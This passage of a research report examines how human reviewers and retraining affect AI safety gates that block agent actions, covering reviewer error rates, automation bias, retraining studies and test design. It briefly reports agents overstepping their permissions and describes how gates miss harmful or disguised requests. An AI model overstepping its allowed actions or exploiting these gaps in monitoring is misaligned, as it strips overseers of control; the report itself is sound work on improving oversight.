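About 86% of the dangerous actions are labelled "acceptable", and only about 4% of the "dangerous" labels are correct. Overall, 96% of the labels are correct, which is lower than the 99% that would be correct if every action were labelled "acceptable".

The labels are nearly useless for testing a gate. A perfect gate would block the 10 dangerous actions and nothing else. Measured against these labels, it would appear to miss 96% of harmful actions, because it would allow 29.7 of the 31.1 actions that reviewers rejected, and it would appear to have a false-block rate of 0.9%. A gate that allowed everything would get nearly the same scores, 100% and 0%. Retraining on these labels would reward a gate for allowing most of the dangerous actions.

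Even with better reviewers, most "dangerous" labels would be wrong because dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of 1,000 actions were dangerous, reviewers with the rates from Yan's experiment (59.6% of harm caught, 5.9% of acceptable actions refused) would catch about six of them but wrongly reject about 58 of the 990 acceptable actions. About 9% of their "dangerous" labels would then be right. The 1% rate is invented, and the labels would be worse if dangerous actions were rarer.

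The "acceptable" labels look much better, since more than 99% of them are right. They appeal to an operator trying to reduce false blocks, because the gate needs acceptable examples. But the few wrong ones are dangerous actions that a person found easy to approve, which are the cases where the gate's decision matters most.

### When the reviewer knows what the gate decided

People reviewing blocked items are tempted to agree that an item is harmful, whereas people answering an approval prompt are tempted to let things through. The gate has already labeled the blocked item harmful, and agreeing with that label leaves the block in place.

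People tend to trust automated outputs too much and discount information that contradicts them, which psychologists call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured it on questions where an AI model had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when that suggestion was right and 61% when it was wrong.

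Those participants were answering questions rather than reviewing blocks, but their rates can illustrate the danger. If reviewers had the same rates when checking the gate that blocked 400 actions, 300 of them acceptable, they would uphold 183 of the 300 false blocks and overturn 23 of the 100 correct ones. They would therefore call 140 of the 400 actions acceptable, or 35%, when the true share is 75%.

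Showing reviewers the gate's reasons can make deference worse. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid raters whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI assistant had already researched each sentence, and different groups of raters saw different parts of its work. The study concentrated on 280 sentences where the assistant had low confidence.

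Without help, raters were right about 71.3% of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly. Seeing its evidence, reasoning and verdict raised this to 86%. But on sentences that the assistant had got wrong, the same information made raters significantly less accurate than those with no help, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Raters found the explanation persuasive whether or not it was true, which makes it a poor way to help a person find the gate's mistakes.

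Reviewers also disagree less often when disagreeing takes more effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type in the right figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but also "corrected" fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same.

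An operator could produce this effect by accident. If upholding a block takes one click but overturning it requires a written justification, reviewers will probably uphold more false blocks. Paying reviewers for accuracy may not offset this, since a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Participants who were less favourable towards AI accepted fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

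### Tiredness and rarity

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment looks like fatigue, but it could also be learning. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and people are more likely to miss what they don't expect.

Psychologists have studied this in visual search since Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target that appeared in only some pictures. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, targets appear in well under 1% of cases, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Harmful agent actions are presumably at least as rare. The size of the effect may differ, though, because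 reading a command is not the same as searching an X-ray.

An experiment on programmers suggests that expectation can matter even when people have had little time to tire. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people six short tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the available checks despite a hidden defect, while in others it visibly failed them. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

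Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. If the difference is real, a single success was enough to make people relax again. The groups were small (12 and 6 people), and seeing a visible failure earlier made no difference overall, so the experiment needs repeating.

Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those tasks. An operator therefore cannot remove most of these errors by discarding the labels that reviewers felt unsure about. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

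Rarity can also lead people to accept milder cases as targets. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes both this effect and the more usual one, in which people report fewer targets when targets are rare. Which effect appears can depend on whether people learn after each decision if they were right. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a small shift toward accepting milder cases. When clear symptoms became less common in the examples, participants began to count as mental illness some symptoms they would otherwise have excluded.

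This second effect could be the bigger problem for labels on a gate's decisions. As a gate improves, obvious attacks may disappear from the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers then start to call borderline requests harmful, their labels will push the gate to block more. An operator also won't be able to compare this year's false-block rate directly with last year's, because the reviewers' standard will have changed.

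### Who is judging, and whose words

Some disagreements between reviewers come from differences in their backgrounds. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that in several widely used datasets, tweets with features of African American English had higher toxicity ratings. Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. In an experiment, annotators were less likely to rate a tweet in African American English as offensive when the researchers told them its dialect.

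*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) examined how annotators' beliefs related to their toxicity ratings. Annotators who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Their labels would therefore cause both false blocks and misses, so making a gate stricter or more lenient would not correct both kinds of error.

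Later findings are mixed. The moderation model in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* also seemed to react more to wording than to the group mentioned. On the emissions task, where every item had an objectively right answer, Beck and colleagues found some differences by sex, age and ethnicity but no consistent pattern. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than these demographic traits did.

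Operators usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) warns that this can systematically under-represent annotators from minority groups. If one annotator in five knows that a phrase is friendly banter and the other four take it as abuse, the majority label will be abuse.

### Errors that more reviewers cannot remove

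Hiring more reviewers removes errors only if they are random. If each of five reviewers is right with probability p, and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and there were between five and six ratings per sentence. If their errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual figure was only 80.6% because raters tended to be wrong about the same sentences.

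When most people misunderstand an item, voting makes the label worse. Beck and colleagues planted different kinds of error in their emissions figures. People caught 82% of the misprints but only 31% of the errors that required understanding a rule about which emissions count. By the formula, a majority vote of five such people would catch about 18% of these rule errors.

By the same arithmetic, if five people like Anthropic's testers voted on whether to approve each command, the majority would stop only about 2% of the dangerous ones. Treating a command as dangerous if any one of the five objected would catch about 52%, but if each person rejects 3% of acceptable commands, it would also wrongly flag about 14% of them. These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which is generous because some commands are probably easier to overlook than others.

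A gate can cause reviewers to make the same error. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to sort quotations from community meetings by theme, with five people labelling each quotation. When people worked unaided, the majority chose about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the majority chose 81–87% of them. The suggestions saved no time but made people more confident.

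Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both sets of majority labels. Its average score (on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.47 on the labels made without suggestions to 0.79 on those made with them, although its answers were the same. An operator who shows reviewers a gate's verdicts and then tests the gate on their labels would also report an improvement that had not happened. All five annotators agreed with the model's labels 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the interface had already highlighted those labels. A manager could easily take the higher agreement as a sign of quality, so checking agreement among reviewers would not reveal the problem.

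Sorting quotations by theme is more subjective than deciding whether a command deletes a database. So the effect is probably stronger for questions such as whether a biology request is too risky than for questions where the facts are clear.

### What improves the labels

The best-supported remedy is to show reviewers the assistant's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or conclusion. Of the nine forms of help that Jain and colleagues tested, only this one made raters more accurate overall. Accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters did better where the assistant had been right and no worse where it had been wrong. For a blocked code push, the equivalent would be to show the reviewer the user's request, the command and who owns the destination, and to reveal the gate's decision only after the reviewer has answered.

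Even this help had disappeared when Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of raters again. Practice had raised the raters' unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence alone no longer helped them, and the full explanation with a confidence score now made them less accurate. An operator would need to repeat such tests as its reviewers gain experience.

Planted test items have a more mixed record. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* presents them as a way to make people miss fewer rare targets. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each mammogram. Earlier, Wolfe and colleagues had tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people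 whether they were right. It also raised false alarms. If a gate's reviewers were trained this way, they might give fewer wrong "acceptable" labels but more wrong "harmful" ones.

Planted items are useful even if they do not make anyone more vigilant, because they measure how wrong the reviewers are. Let s be the share of planted harmful items that reviewers flag, r the share of planted acceptable items that they flag, and q the share of real items that they flag. The real share of harmful items, b, satisfies q = bs + (1 − b)r, and so

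b = (q − r) / (s − r).

With the rates from the thousand prompts, q is 3.106%, and the formula recovers the true base rate of 1%. When reviewers are poor, a small change in q moves the estimate a lot. If they happened to flag 3.5% of the real items, the estimate would rise to 4.7%. With reviewers as good as Yan's participants, the same increase of about 0.4 percentage points in q would move the estimate by only 0.7 points. The correction applies only to the total and doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so it helps to measure a gate but not to retrain one. It also assumes that reviewers treat planted items like real ones, and they may not if the planted ones are more obvious.

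Asking users to make fewer, larger decisions sounds promising, since they give more thought to a plan than to a command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that besides watching agents work, developers already set limits in advance, plan tasks with the agent, and review the results afterwards.

But fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. Before the simulated day began, one group in Yan's experiment wrote general rules, such as never deleting anything or always asking before spending money. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. In 114 of the 140 rules, participants had chosen "ask", which put off the decision, and they then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them. Because the experiment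 compared two complete designs, it can't show which part of the design caused the worse result. It does suggest that asking people for broader decisions helps only if they don't defer them.

Making prompts more informative may matter as much as showing fewer of them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. This is only a correlation, and cautious people may be more likely both to inspect changes and to reject risky actions.

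Specialist reviewers should help most with errors of understanding, such as missing the emissions rule, as most people did. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people who use coding agents heavily are not necessarily good at judging them. Expertise also doesn't stop people from missing rare targets, since radiologists and airport screeners miss them too.

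Recording disagreement has the least direct evidence, but it takes little extra work. If three reviewers call a request acceptable and two call it harmful, an operator can store the three-to-two split instead of a plain "acceptable". It can then send divided cases to a specialist, or check whether the reviewers who disagree share a dialect or a profession. A split may also show that the written policy is unclear, in which case more votes won't settle the matter. The counts are informative only if the reviewers worked separately and without seeing the gate's decision, since otherwise they may agree because they followed the gate or each other.

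## Retraining studies: does human feedback make the gate more accurate?

Suppose a gate stops an agent from pushing code to a company's second repository, and a reviewer decides that the push was acceptable. The operator can use that correction in at least five ways. Some can reduce both false blocks and misses, while others only reduce one by increasing the other.

### Five ways to use a correction

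Retraining changes the gate itself. The operator adds the push to the training examples, along with older ones so that the gate keeps its existing abilities. The operator then trains and tests a new version. Both error rates can fall if the gate learns to distinguish the company's repositories from everyone else's.

Moving the threshold takes much less work. The operator collects the gate's scores on acceptable items, picks a tolerable false-block rate, such as 0.4%, and sets the threshold at the score that only that share of the items exceed. This can lower false blocks or missed harmful items, but not both. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested small classifiers that read a main model's internal activity, after an update to the main model. Resetting the threshold brought the false-block rate back to within about 2% of its target. In one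 setting, however, the classifiers then caught fewer harmful prompts than before the update. The share caught fell from 39.6% to 35.1% in one dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% in another.

If the gate reads a written policy, the operator can find the rule behind a false block, reword it, and run the labelled examples through the gate again. A clearer rule can reduce both false positives and false negatives. Anthropic combined this with retraining when it narrowed the biology gate on Fable 5.

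A local exception is quicker still. Someone adds the second repository to a list of trusted destinations, and the gate then allows that company's pushes to it. This removes a false block but cannot prevent a miss, and it may cause one if the agent later sends secrets there. Combining local exceptions with local prohibitions can reduce both kinds of error.

Finally, the gate can pass uncertain cases to a person. The operator sets two thresholds, and the gate allows items that score below the lower one, blocks items that score above the upper one, and sends the rest for review. This reduces both false positives and false negatives if people judge the uncertain cases better than the gate does.

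### A gate with corrections and without them

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. The study used a small language model as the gate and simulated 5 to 10 days of use, with 50 or 60 cases a day about privacy or harmful agent behaviour. After each day, the system received the correct label for every case it had got wrong.

The system gave the gate written rules instead of retraining it. A stronger model wrote the rules based on the gate's mistakes, and the gate read the relevant ones when it judged later cases. One rule, for example, was that people in confidential jobs may share public information. If similar cases had different labels, the system added narrower rules to distinguish them.

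Kim and colleagues report macro-F1. The F1 score for a class combines its precision with the share of its items that the gate identifies, and macro-F1 averages the scores for acceptable and harmful items. A perfect gate scores 1. They also reversed some of the corrections at random to imitate mistaken users:

| System | All corrections right | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate without corrections | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
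| Gate shown similar corrected cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Gate shown general rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Every method of using corrections beat the unassisted gate, even when a fifth of the corrections were wrong. Wrong corrections did the most damage to general rules because one bad label could produce a rule that affected many later cases.

LiSA limits this damage by ignoring a general rule until enough cases support it. It treats a rule's reliability as unknown and calculates a value that the reliability exceeds with 95% probability. After s confirmations and no contradictions, that value is

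0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

LiSA requires a value of 0.55 before a rule reaches the gate. Four confirmations give 0.549 and five give 0.607, so a rule needs five. Kim and colleagues found that, with 20% of corrections reversed, removing this check lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854.

Some of LiSA's improvement came from using a stronger model to write the rules rather than from the corrections. When the small model also wrote the rules, the score was 0.915 instead of 0.962. This kept about two thirds of the improvement over the unassisted gate, so the corrections probably account for most of it.

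No users took part in the experiment, though. The corrections came from the datasets' own labels and covered every mistake, including every miss, whereas real users seldom report misses. People's labeling errors also tend to go in one direction. Reviewers like Anthropic's paid testers would label about 86% of dangerous actions acceptable, much worse than randomly reversing 20% of labels. Macro-F1 combines false blocks and misses into one score, so the results don't show how much false blocks fell. The experiment is good evidence that a gate can learn from accurate corrections, but it doesn't test whether users would supply them.

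### A guard retrained in six rounds

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, studied a guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to businesses. They retrained it six times between April and June 2026, each time to deal with a threat it had handled badly in live traffic.

Sangfor's security team starts each round by confirming that the guard has a systematic weakness, collecting at least 30 examples, and writing down what the guard should block and what it should allow. For gambling, it should block coaching on how to bet but allow research on gambling or warnings against it. These steps take about two hours.

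Language models then write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half acceptable, and check the labels against the team's boundary. In the gambling round, the acceptable examples were all about gambling too, so the guard could not tell them from the harmful ones by topic alone. The current guard classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guard misclassified at least once or classified with low confidence, plus some easier ones, and trains a fresh copy of the underlying model on the data from all rounds so far.

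If the result falls slightly short, a second stage of training rewards correct verdicts and penalises misses more heavily than false blocks. Two of the six rounds needed it. Ming and colleagues give both error rates for two of the threats:

| Threat | Guard | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Original | 71 of 399 (17.8%) | 205 of 357 (57.4%) |
| Gambling | Retrained | 6 of 399 (1.5%) | 4 of 357 (1.1%) |
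| A type of disguised request | Original | 430 of 643 (66.9%) | 33 of 1,260 (2.6%) |
| A type of disguised request | Retrained | 11 of 643 (1.7%) | 29 of 1,260 (2.3%) |

False blocks and misses both fell for gambling. For the disguised requests, the original guard blocked nearly all the harmful ones but also most of the harmless ones. Retraining removed almost all of those false blocks without adding misses. Changing the threshold could not have done this, so the guard must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

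Ming and colleagues built the test sets largely from the deployed guard's mistakes, so the rates before retraining are not typical of ordinary traffic. Test sets like these make the old guard look bad and leave plenty of room for improvement. The guard's false-block rate on all its traffic could have been far below 17.8%, but the paper does not report it.

Ming and colleagues also found that training only on examples the guard found hard gave worse results than adding easy ones. With only hard examples, the gambling guard had a false-block rate of 8.8% and a miss rate of 10.1%. For the disguised requests, the rates were 3.1% and 10.6%. Adding easy examples improved all four rates, but for gambling the false-block rate depended on which easy examples were added. It fell to 1.5% when most of them came from the side the guard already handled well, but only to 8.0% when most came from the other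 side, even though that training set was larger. Appeals and incident reports consist almost entirely of the gate's mistakes, so an operator who retrains on them should also include cases the gate already gets right.

Sangfor used to label the new data by hand, which took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Replacing those labels with model-written examples did not measurably reduce the guard's accuracy. The two hours people still spent noticing the weakness and defining the boundary may have been essential to the improvement, but no experiment left that work out. The system dealt with 14 of 15 threats in two months, and people took over the last one, which involved a language that the models wrote poorly.

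### Rewriting the rules at Uber

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that Uber uses with its customer-facing agents. For each agent, a language model reads a list of permitted tasks and blocks requests and replies that fall outside it. The researchers also tried a classifier trained on examples from particular agents, but it did worse on agents it had not seen and needed retraining whenever an agent's job changed.

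They tested the gate on 2,000 messages for four imaginary agents, such as one for banking and one for travel. They began with a general description of each agent, replaced it with a list of tasks, and then revised the list once after studying the gate's mistakes:

| What the gate reads | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| General description | 37 of 1,004 (3.7%) | 249 of 996 (25.0%) |
| List of permitted tasks | 37 of 1,004 (3.7%) | 99 of 996 (9.9%) |
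| Revised list | 36 of 1,004 (3.6%) | 47 of 996 (4.7%) |
| Permitted and prohibited tasks | 82 of 1,004 (8.2%) | 20 of 996 (2.0%) |

The revision halved the misses and did not change the number of false blocks. Most of the misses it removed were harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking the banking agent to book a flight. Detection of these requests rose from 83.3% to 93.5%, while detection of attacks rose only from 96.8% to 97.0%. Adding a list of prohibited tasks raised detection but more than doubled the false blocks.

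Revising the rules and testing them on the same messages could exaggerate the benefit, so Pal and colleagues also split the messages in half, using one half to find mistakes and the other to test the revision. Misses fell from 11.0% to 4.8%, and false blocks fell from 4.2% to 3.2%. The drop in false blocks is about five messages in 500, which could easily be chance. When they split the messages three ways and revised the rules twice, the second revision cut misses from 5.1% to 2.7%, but false blocks rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. Each version was tested on different messages, so we can't tell whether the new rules caused that rise.

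The benchmark also favours the gate, because its labels follow the same list of tasks that the gate reads, and language models and templates produced most of the messages. It therefore tests whether the gate applies the list, but provides little evidence about whether the list suits customers.

People are more involved in production. A stronger model classifies a sample of interactions without access to the gate's verdicts. Human reviewers then check the cases where the two verdicts differ, and some where they match. A program may propose new rules based on the confirmed mistakes, but it cannot change the labels. A person must approve every change before it takes effect.

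Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in production. The human reviews may well be valuable, but the study does not measure their effect, because it gives no rates from before the reviews began and no comparison with a gate that improved without them.

### Which cases to label

To make better use of reviewers' limited time, operators can use active learning, in which the classifier selects the examples people label next, often those with the least certain predictions. *TRACE: A Multi-Layer Benchmark for Human AI Controller Coordination Under Drift and Failure*, which is unrelated to the guard benchmark of the same name, tested this on records of agents' failures. With active learning, the classifier needed 300 labels to reach a score that took 400 with random selection.

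Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, found no such advantage when they trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using up to 530 labels. None of the four active learning methods they used to choose comments for labelling reliably beat random selection, whether people or language models supplied the labels. They had already filtered the comments for relevance, which may have left little room for active learning to help.

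*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) points out that people are also likely to be unsure about the cases that confuse a classifier. Active learning may therefore collect the labels that are most often wrong. An operator who uses it still needs a random audit sample to measure the gate's error rates.

Hakimi and colleagues also compared human labels with machine labels. They trained one set of classifiers on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, and another on 24,774 labels by GPT-5.2, which cost $28. The classifiers trained on machine labels scored higher in three of four comparisons, judged against the majority votes of human annotators. Both sets of classifiers made about 2.1 false flags for every miss. When a different language model supplied the labels, the ratio was 3.2, so an operator who switches labelling models may unintentionally change the balance between false blocks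 and misses.

The researchers got good machine labels only after asking separately whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays them negatively. GPT-5.2 labelled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition hostile when asked a single question, but 34% when asked two, which was close to the human rate. The single question had apparently led it to flag any negative comment that mentioned immigration. Human annotators had also agreed poorly when asked a single question. Splitting a question is an easy change for an operator whose reviewers or models react to alarming words.

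This study is about social media moderation, and the human labels in its training data came from one crowd worker per comment. Labels from specialists who review agent actions might help more. But the study undermines the assumption that human labels always train a better classifier than machine labels.

### When it pays to ask a person

Passing a case to a person costs time, and the person may get it wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) takes both into account when it derives the point at which review becomes worthwhile. A simple version works as follows. Let C_review be the cost of a review, s the share of harmful items that reviewers flag, and r the share of acceptable items that they flag. With p as the probability of harm, review is cheaper than allowing the item if

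p > (C_review + rC_false) / (sC_miss + rC_false),

and cheaper than blocking it if

p < ((1 − r)C_false − C_review) / ((1 − r)C_false + (1 − s)C_miss).

Suppose a false block costs 1 unit, a miss 1,000 and a review 0.1. The range of cases worth reviewing depends heavily on the reviewers:

| Reviewers | Harmful items flagged | Acceptable items flagged | Probability of harm at which review pays |
|---|---|---|---|
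| Like Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 3% (assumed) | 0.096% to 0.101% |
| Like Yan's participants | 59.6% | 5.9% | 0.027% to 0.21% |
| Specialists (invented) | 95% | 5% | 0.016% to 1.7% |

Almost no cases are worth sending to reviewers like Anthropic's testers, so the operator may as well let the gate decide everything. Specialists are worth consulting about many more cases.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) notes that operators still lack practical guidance on where to set the two thresholds. Setting them from data is harder because people's verdicts arrive late and only for the cases the system refers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies how a system can learn which cases to refer under those conditions when reviewers are also busy.

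Referral also misses mistakes that the gate makes with high confidence. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of their mistakes, compared with 11–39% for those trained on machine labels. An operator who switches to cheap machine labels may therefore get a more accurate gate that refers a smaller share of its mistakes to people.

*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) warns that referral can be unfair too, depending on whose messages the system sends for review. If a gate has low confidence on messages that mix two languages, for example, people who write that way will wait longer even when reviewers clear every message.

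### How a retrained gate gets worse

Correcting a guard on one kind of case can make it worse at others. Sangfor's first retraining happened to make the guard better at catching a kind of attack it had not trained on. The guard lost that gain in the second round, which trained it on an unrelated threat. The F1 scores imply that the share of 500 such attacks it missed rose from about 36% to 45%, roughly the same as before the first retraining. In the fifth round, the second stage of training improved the scores on all five threats covered so far but lowered the score on a sixth from 73.2 to 68.7 (out of 100). Sangfor's release rule covers only the current threat and earlier ones, so it would not have counted this drop.

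Retraining can also make a gate worse at recognising harm. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three guards (Llama Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian) on entirely harmless data for a specialised task. They found that such training can destroy a guard's ability to recognise harm, even without an attacker, because it disrupts the internal patterns that separate harmful from harmless text. Successful appeals are also harmless examples, so an operator who retrains only on them runs a similar risk. The false-block rate would look excellent even if the gate no longer caught anything harmful.

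Keeping old examples in the training data seems to help. After six rounds, Sangfor's guard scored higher than the original on five of six general safety benchmarks and only 0.2 points lower on the other. Hossain and colleagues instead propose a training penalty for changes to the patterns the guard needs.

Another problem is that repeated testing makes a gate look better without improving it. Suppose an operator trains 20 new versions, none better than the old gate, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the operator then picks the version with the best score, that score will also overstate its accuracy. Sangfor's published scores appear to come from the same test sets used to decide whether each version was ready for release, so they may be somewhat too high.

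Pal and colleagues guard against this by dividing examples into groups before anyone revises the rules. They keep near-duplicates and messages from the same attack campaign in the same group, so that a test case is not just a reworded version of one that prompted the revision.

### A retest on attacks that the developer never saw

Apollo Research used a stricter test for auto mode. It shared some synthetic attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the classifier on other attacks that Anthropic never had access to. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

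The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both the shared and the secret attacks. If the old version also missed 12% of the secret attacks, it would have missed 120 out of 1,000. The new version would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 of the 880 that the old version caught, for a total of 78 misses. These new misses would cancel nearly a third of the improvement, which can't be seen from the overall rate.

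Some of these changes could be random. If a classifier sometimes gives different verdicts on the same case, the old version, run again, would also catch a few attacks it had missed and miss a few it had caught. Comparing two runs of the old version would show how much change to expect by chance.

Anthropic could not tune the classifier to the secret attacks, so the exercise is good evidence that the changes carried over to new attacks. But Anthropic reported no false-block rate, so the classifier may simply have become stricter. Apollo could have settled this by adding several thousand acceptable actions to the secret test.

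### Deciding whether to accept a retrained gate

A hypothetical operator runs an action gate that blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions and misses 17% of harmful ones. The operator has retrained the gate on corrected decisions and hopes this halved the false blocks without adding misses.

Before looking at any results, the operator should write down which messages count as acceptable and what the new gate must achieve. The labelling rules alone can change the outcome. In Uber's benchmark, 180 extra messages combined a permitted request with a forbidden one. Counting them as acceptable instead of forbidden would raise the gate's false-block rate from 3.6% to 17.1%.

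The operator should also set a separate limit for each type of error. Sangfor's release rule requires an F1 score of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 acceptable items, a guard that caught every harmful item could wrongly block 10 acceptable ones and still pass.

Next comes the number of acceptable actions in the test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each gate must judge about

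n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

acceptable actions. With p₁ = 0.4% and p₂ = 0.2%, n is about 11,700. The old gate should block about 47 of them and the new one about 23.

Running both gates on the same actions can reduce the number of actions needed. If the new gate removes half of the old false blocks and adds none, about 3,900 actions are enough. If it removes three quarters but adds new ones equal to a quarter of the old total, the test needs about 7,800. The operator can't know in advance how many false blocks the new gate will remove or add, and should plan for 11,700 actions. False blocks in the same session also tend to share a cause, so the operator should sample actions from as many sessions as possible. With 20 actions per session and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number needed nearly doubles, to about 23,000.

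The harmful set can be smaller because misses are more common. To rule out a rise of five percentage points in the miss rate, an operator needs about 200 harmful examples. That gives an 80% chance of success if the true rate has not changed and the two gates disagree on about 8% of harmful actions, roughly as in the auto mode retest. Anthropic's 52 real oversteps would be too few. Catastrophic actions need their own set and a stricter limit, because the gate could get worse at catching them while the average miss rate still looked good.

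These two sets stay fixed from one version to the next, so developers will gradually learn what is in them. The operator should therefore use them only to reject bad versions, and check on new traffic whether false blocks have fallen.

To test whether retraining made the gate more accurate, the operator runs the new gate alongside the old one, without letting it block anything, on traffic that arrived after training ended. Reviewers judge every action that only one of the gates would block, without knowing which gate it was. They also judge a random sample of the remaining actions, which can reveal mistakes that both gates make. This takes less work than the sample size suggests, because the gates would disagree on only a few dozen out of 11,700 acceptable actions.

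The operator should also break the results down by type of user and type of work. A group with 1,000 acceptable actions is too small to confirm a fall from 0.4% to 0.2%, but large enough to reveal a serious problem. At the old rate, such a group would have four false blocks on average, and ten or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the gate falsely blocks ten of 1,000 acceptable actions by security engineers, the operator should investigate before releasing the gate, even if the overall rate has halved.

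A version that passes can start with a small share of live traffic. The old gate keeps running silently on the same traffic, so the operator can compare the two gates' decisions and switch back at once. Suppose the operator decides in advance to switch back if the new gate falsely blocks 18 or more of its first 5,000 acceptable actions. This rule would wrongly remove the new gate about 1% of the time if its false-block rate really is 0.2%, and would remove it about 70% of the time if the rate is still 0.4%.

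The operator should also switch back to the old gate after a single severe miss if the old gate would have blocked that action. Switching back after every new miss would be too strict, because that rule would have rejected the improved version of auto mode. The operator can then add the failures to the fixed sets, but must draw a new audit sample for the next version, because the old sample has now influenced that version's design.

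## What older automated filters show about appeals and overrides

Automated filters were in use long before AI gates, and people have been contesting their decisions for just as long. Social media companies remove posts and hear appeals, hospital software warns doctors about risky prescriptions that they may go ahead with anyway, and email services hide suspected spam that recipients can retrieve. The experience is useful because it covers years of use by millions of people, but these filters differ from AI gates in several ways:

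| System | Effect of a false positive | Who can undo it | When the truth appears | Adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | A post disappears | The platform, on appeal | When someone rechecks the post against the rules | Many |
| Medication warnings | A doctor loses a few seconds | The doctor, at once | Days or weeks later, in the patient's record | Almost none |
| Spam filters | A message goes to another folder | The recipient, at once | When the recipient reads the message | Many, and organised |
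| AI gates | A request or action stops | Sometimes the user | Often never | Depends on the use |

Spam filters get the best feedback because the recipient can still read all of a message the filter has hidden, whereas an AI safeguard that blocks a question leaves no answer to inspect.

### YouTube's shift to automated removal

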